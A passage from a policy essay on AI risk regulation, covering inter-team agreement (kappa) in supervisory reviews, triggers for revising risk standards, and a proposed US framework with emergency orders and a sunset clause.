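$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this example, at least one team rejected six of the files, but both teams rejected only two.

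With so few developers, it would take years to collect 20 real files. Supervisors could use a mix of old files, with the names removed, and invented ones. They could choose mostly cases near the limit, because everyone will agree on the easy ones. They should record their verdicts before discussing them. A few files should contain planted errors, because two teams that approve everything will agree perfectly even though they miss every error. The AI Office could run the exercise with its own staff first and later invite other countries' institutes to judge the same files under EU rules.

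### Step 8: when to change the standard

Most participants in the *Open Problems* workshop thought that new evidence should trigger updates to risk models, not just the calendar. Their examples included a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a central assumption. A standard could use both, with a full review every year and triggers such as these:

| Trigger | Response |
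|---|---|
| New models solve nearly all of a required benchmark | Replace the benchmark within 90 days |
| Recorded attacks reach three times the predicted number | All developers redo the estimate |
| Estimates for new reference cases stay within a factor of three for two years, for reasons outsiders can check | Prescribe the parts of the method that developers share |
| Kappa between two supervisory teams is below 0.6 | Issue joint guidance and repeat the exercise |

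These numbers are only illustrative, but the regulator should choose its own before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to decide each time that the change isn't quite large enough.

ARI wants federal standards to be able to rise but never fall. That would stop companies from weakening their commitments under competitive pressure, but it could also make a mistake permanent. If the default method gives 2% and later evidence shows that the answer should have been 0.5%, the regulator must be able to correct it. ARI partly allows for this, because the regulator could relax technical requirements as long as the public's margin of safety didn't shrink. In the example, the default could change while the 1% limit stayed the same. Companies will probably present many requests for leniency as corrections of this kind, so the regulator should ask for the same quality of evidence as for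 a tighter rule.

For dangers that appear too quickly for any of these procedures, ARI proposes emergency orders that could immediately halt a model's development or use. The orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

A regulator that began in January 2027 could spend that year on reference cases, require the template from 2028 and apply a numerical limit from 2029, when California's register of auditors is due. If the developers' answers still differed sixteenfold at the end of 2028, the regulator would do better to postpone the limit and keep collecting the estimates and using capability thresholds to decide on releases.
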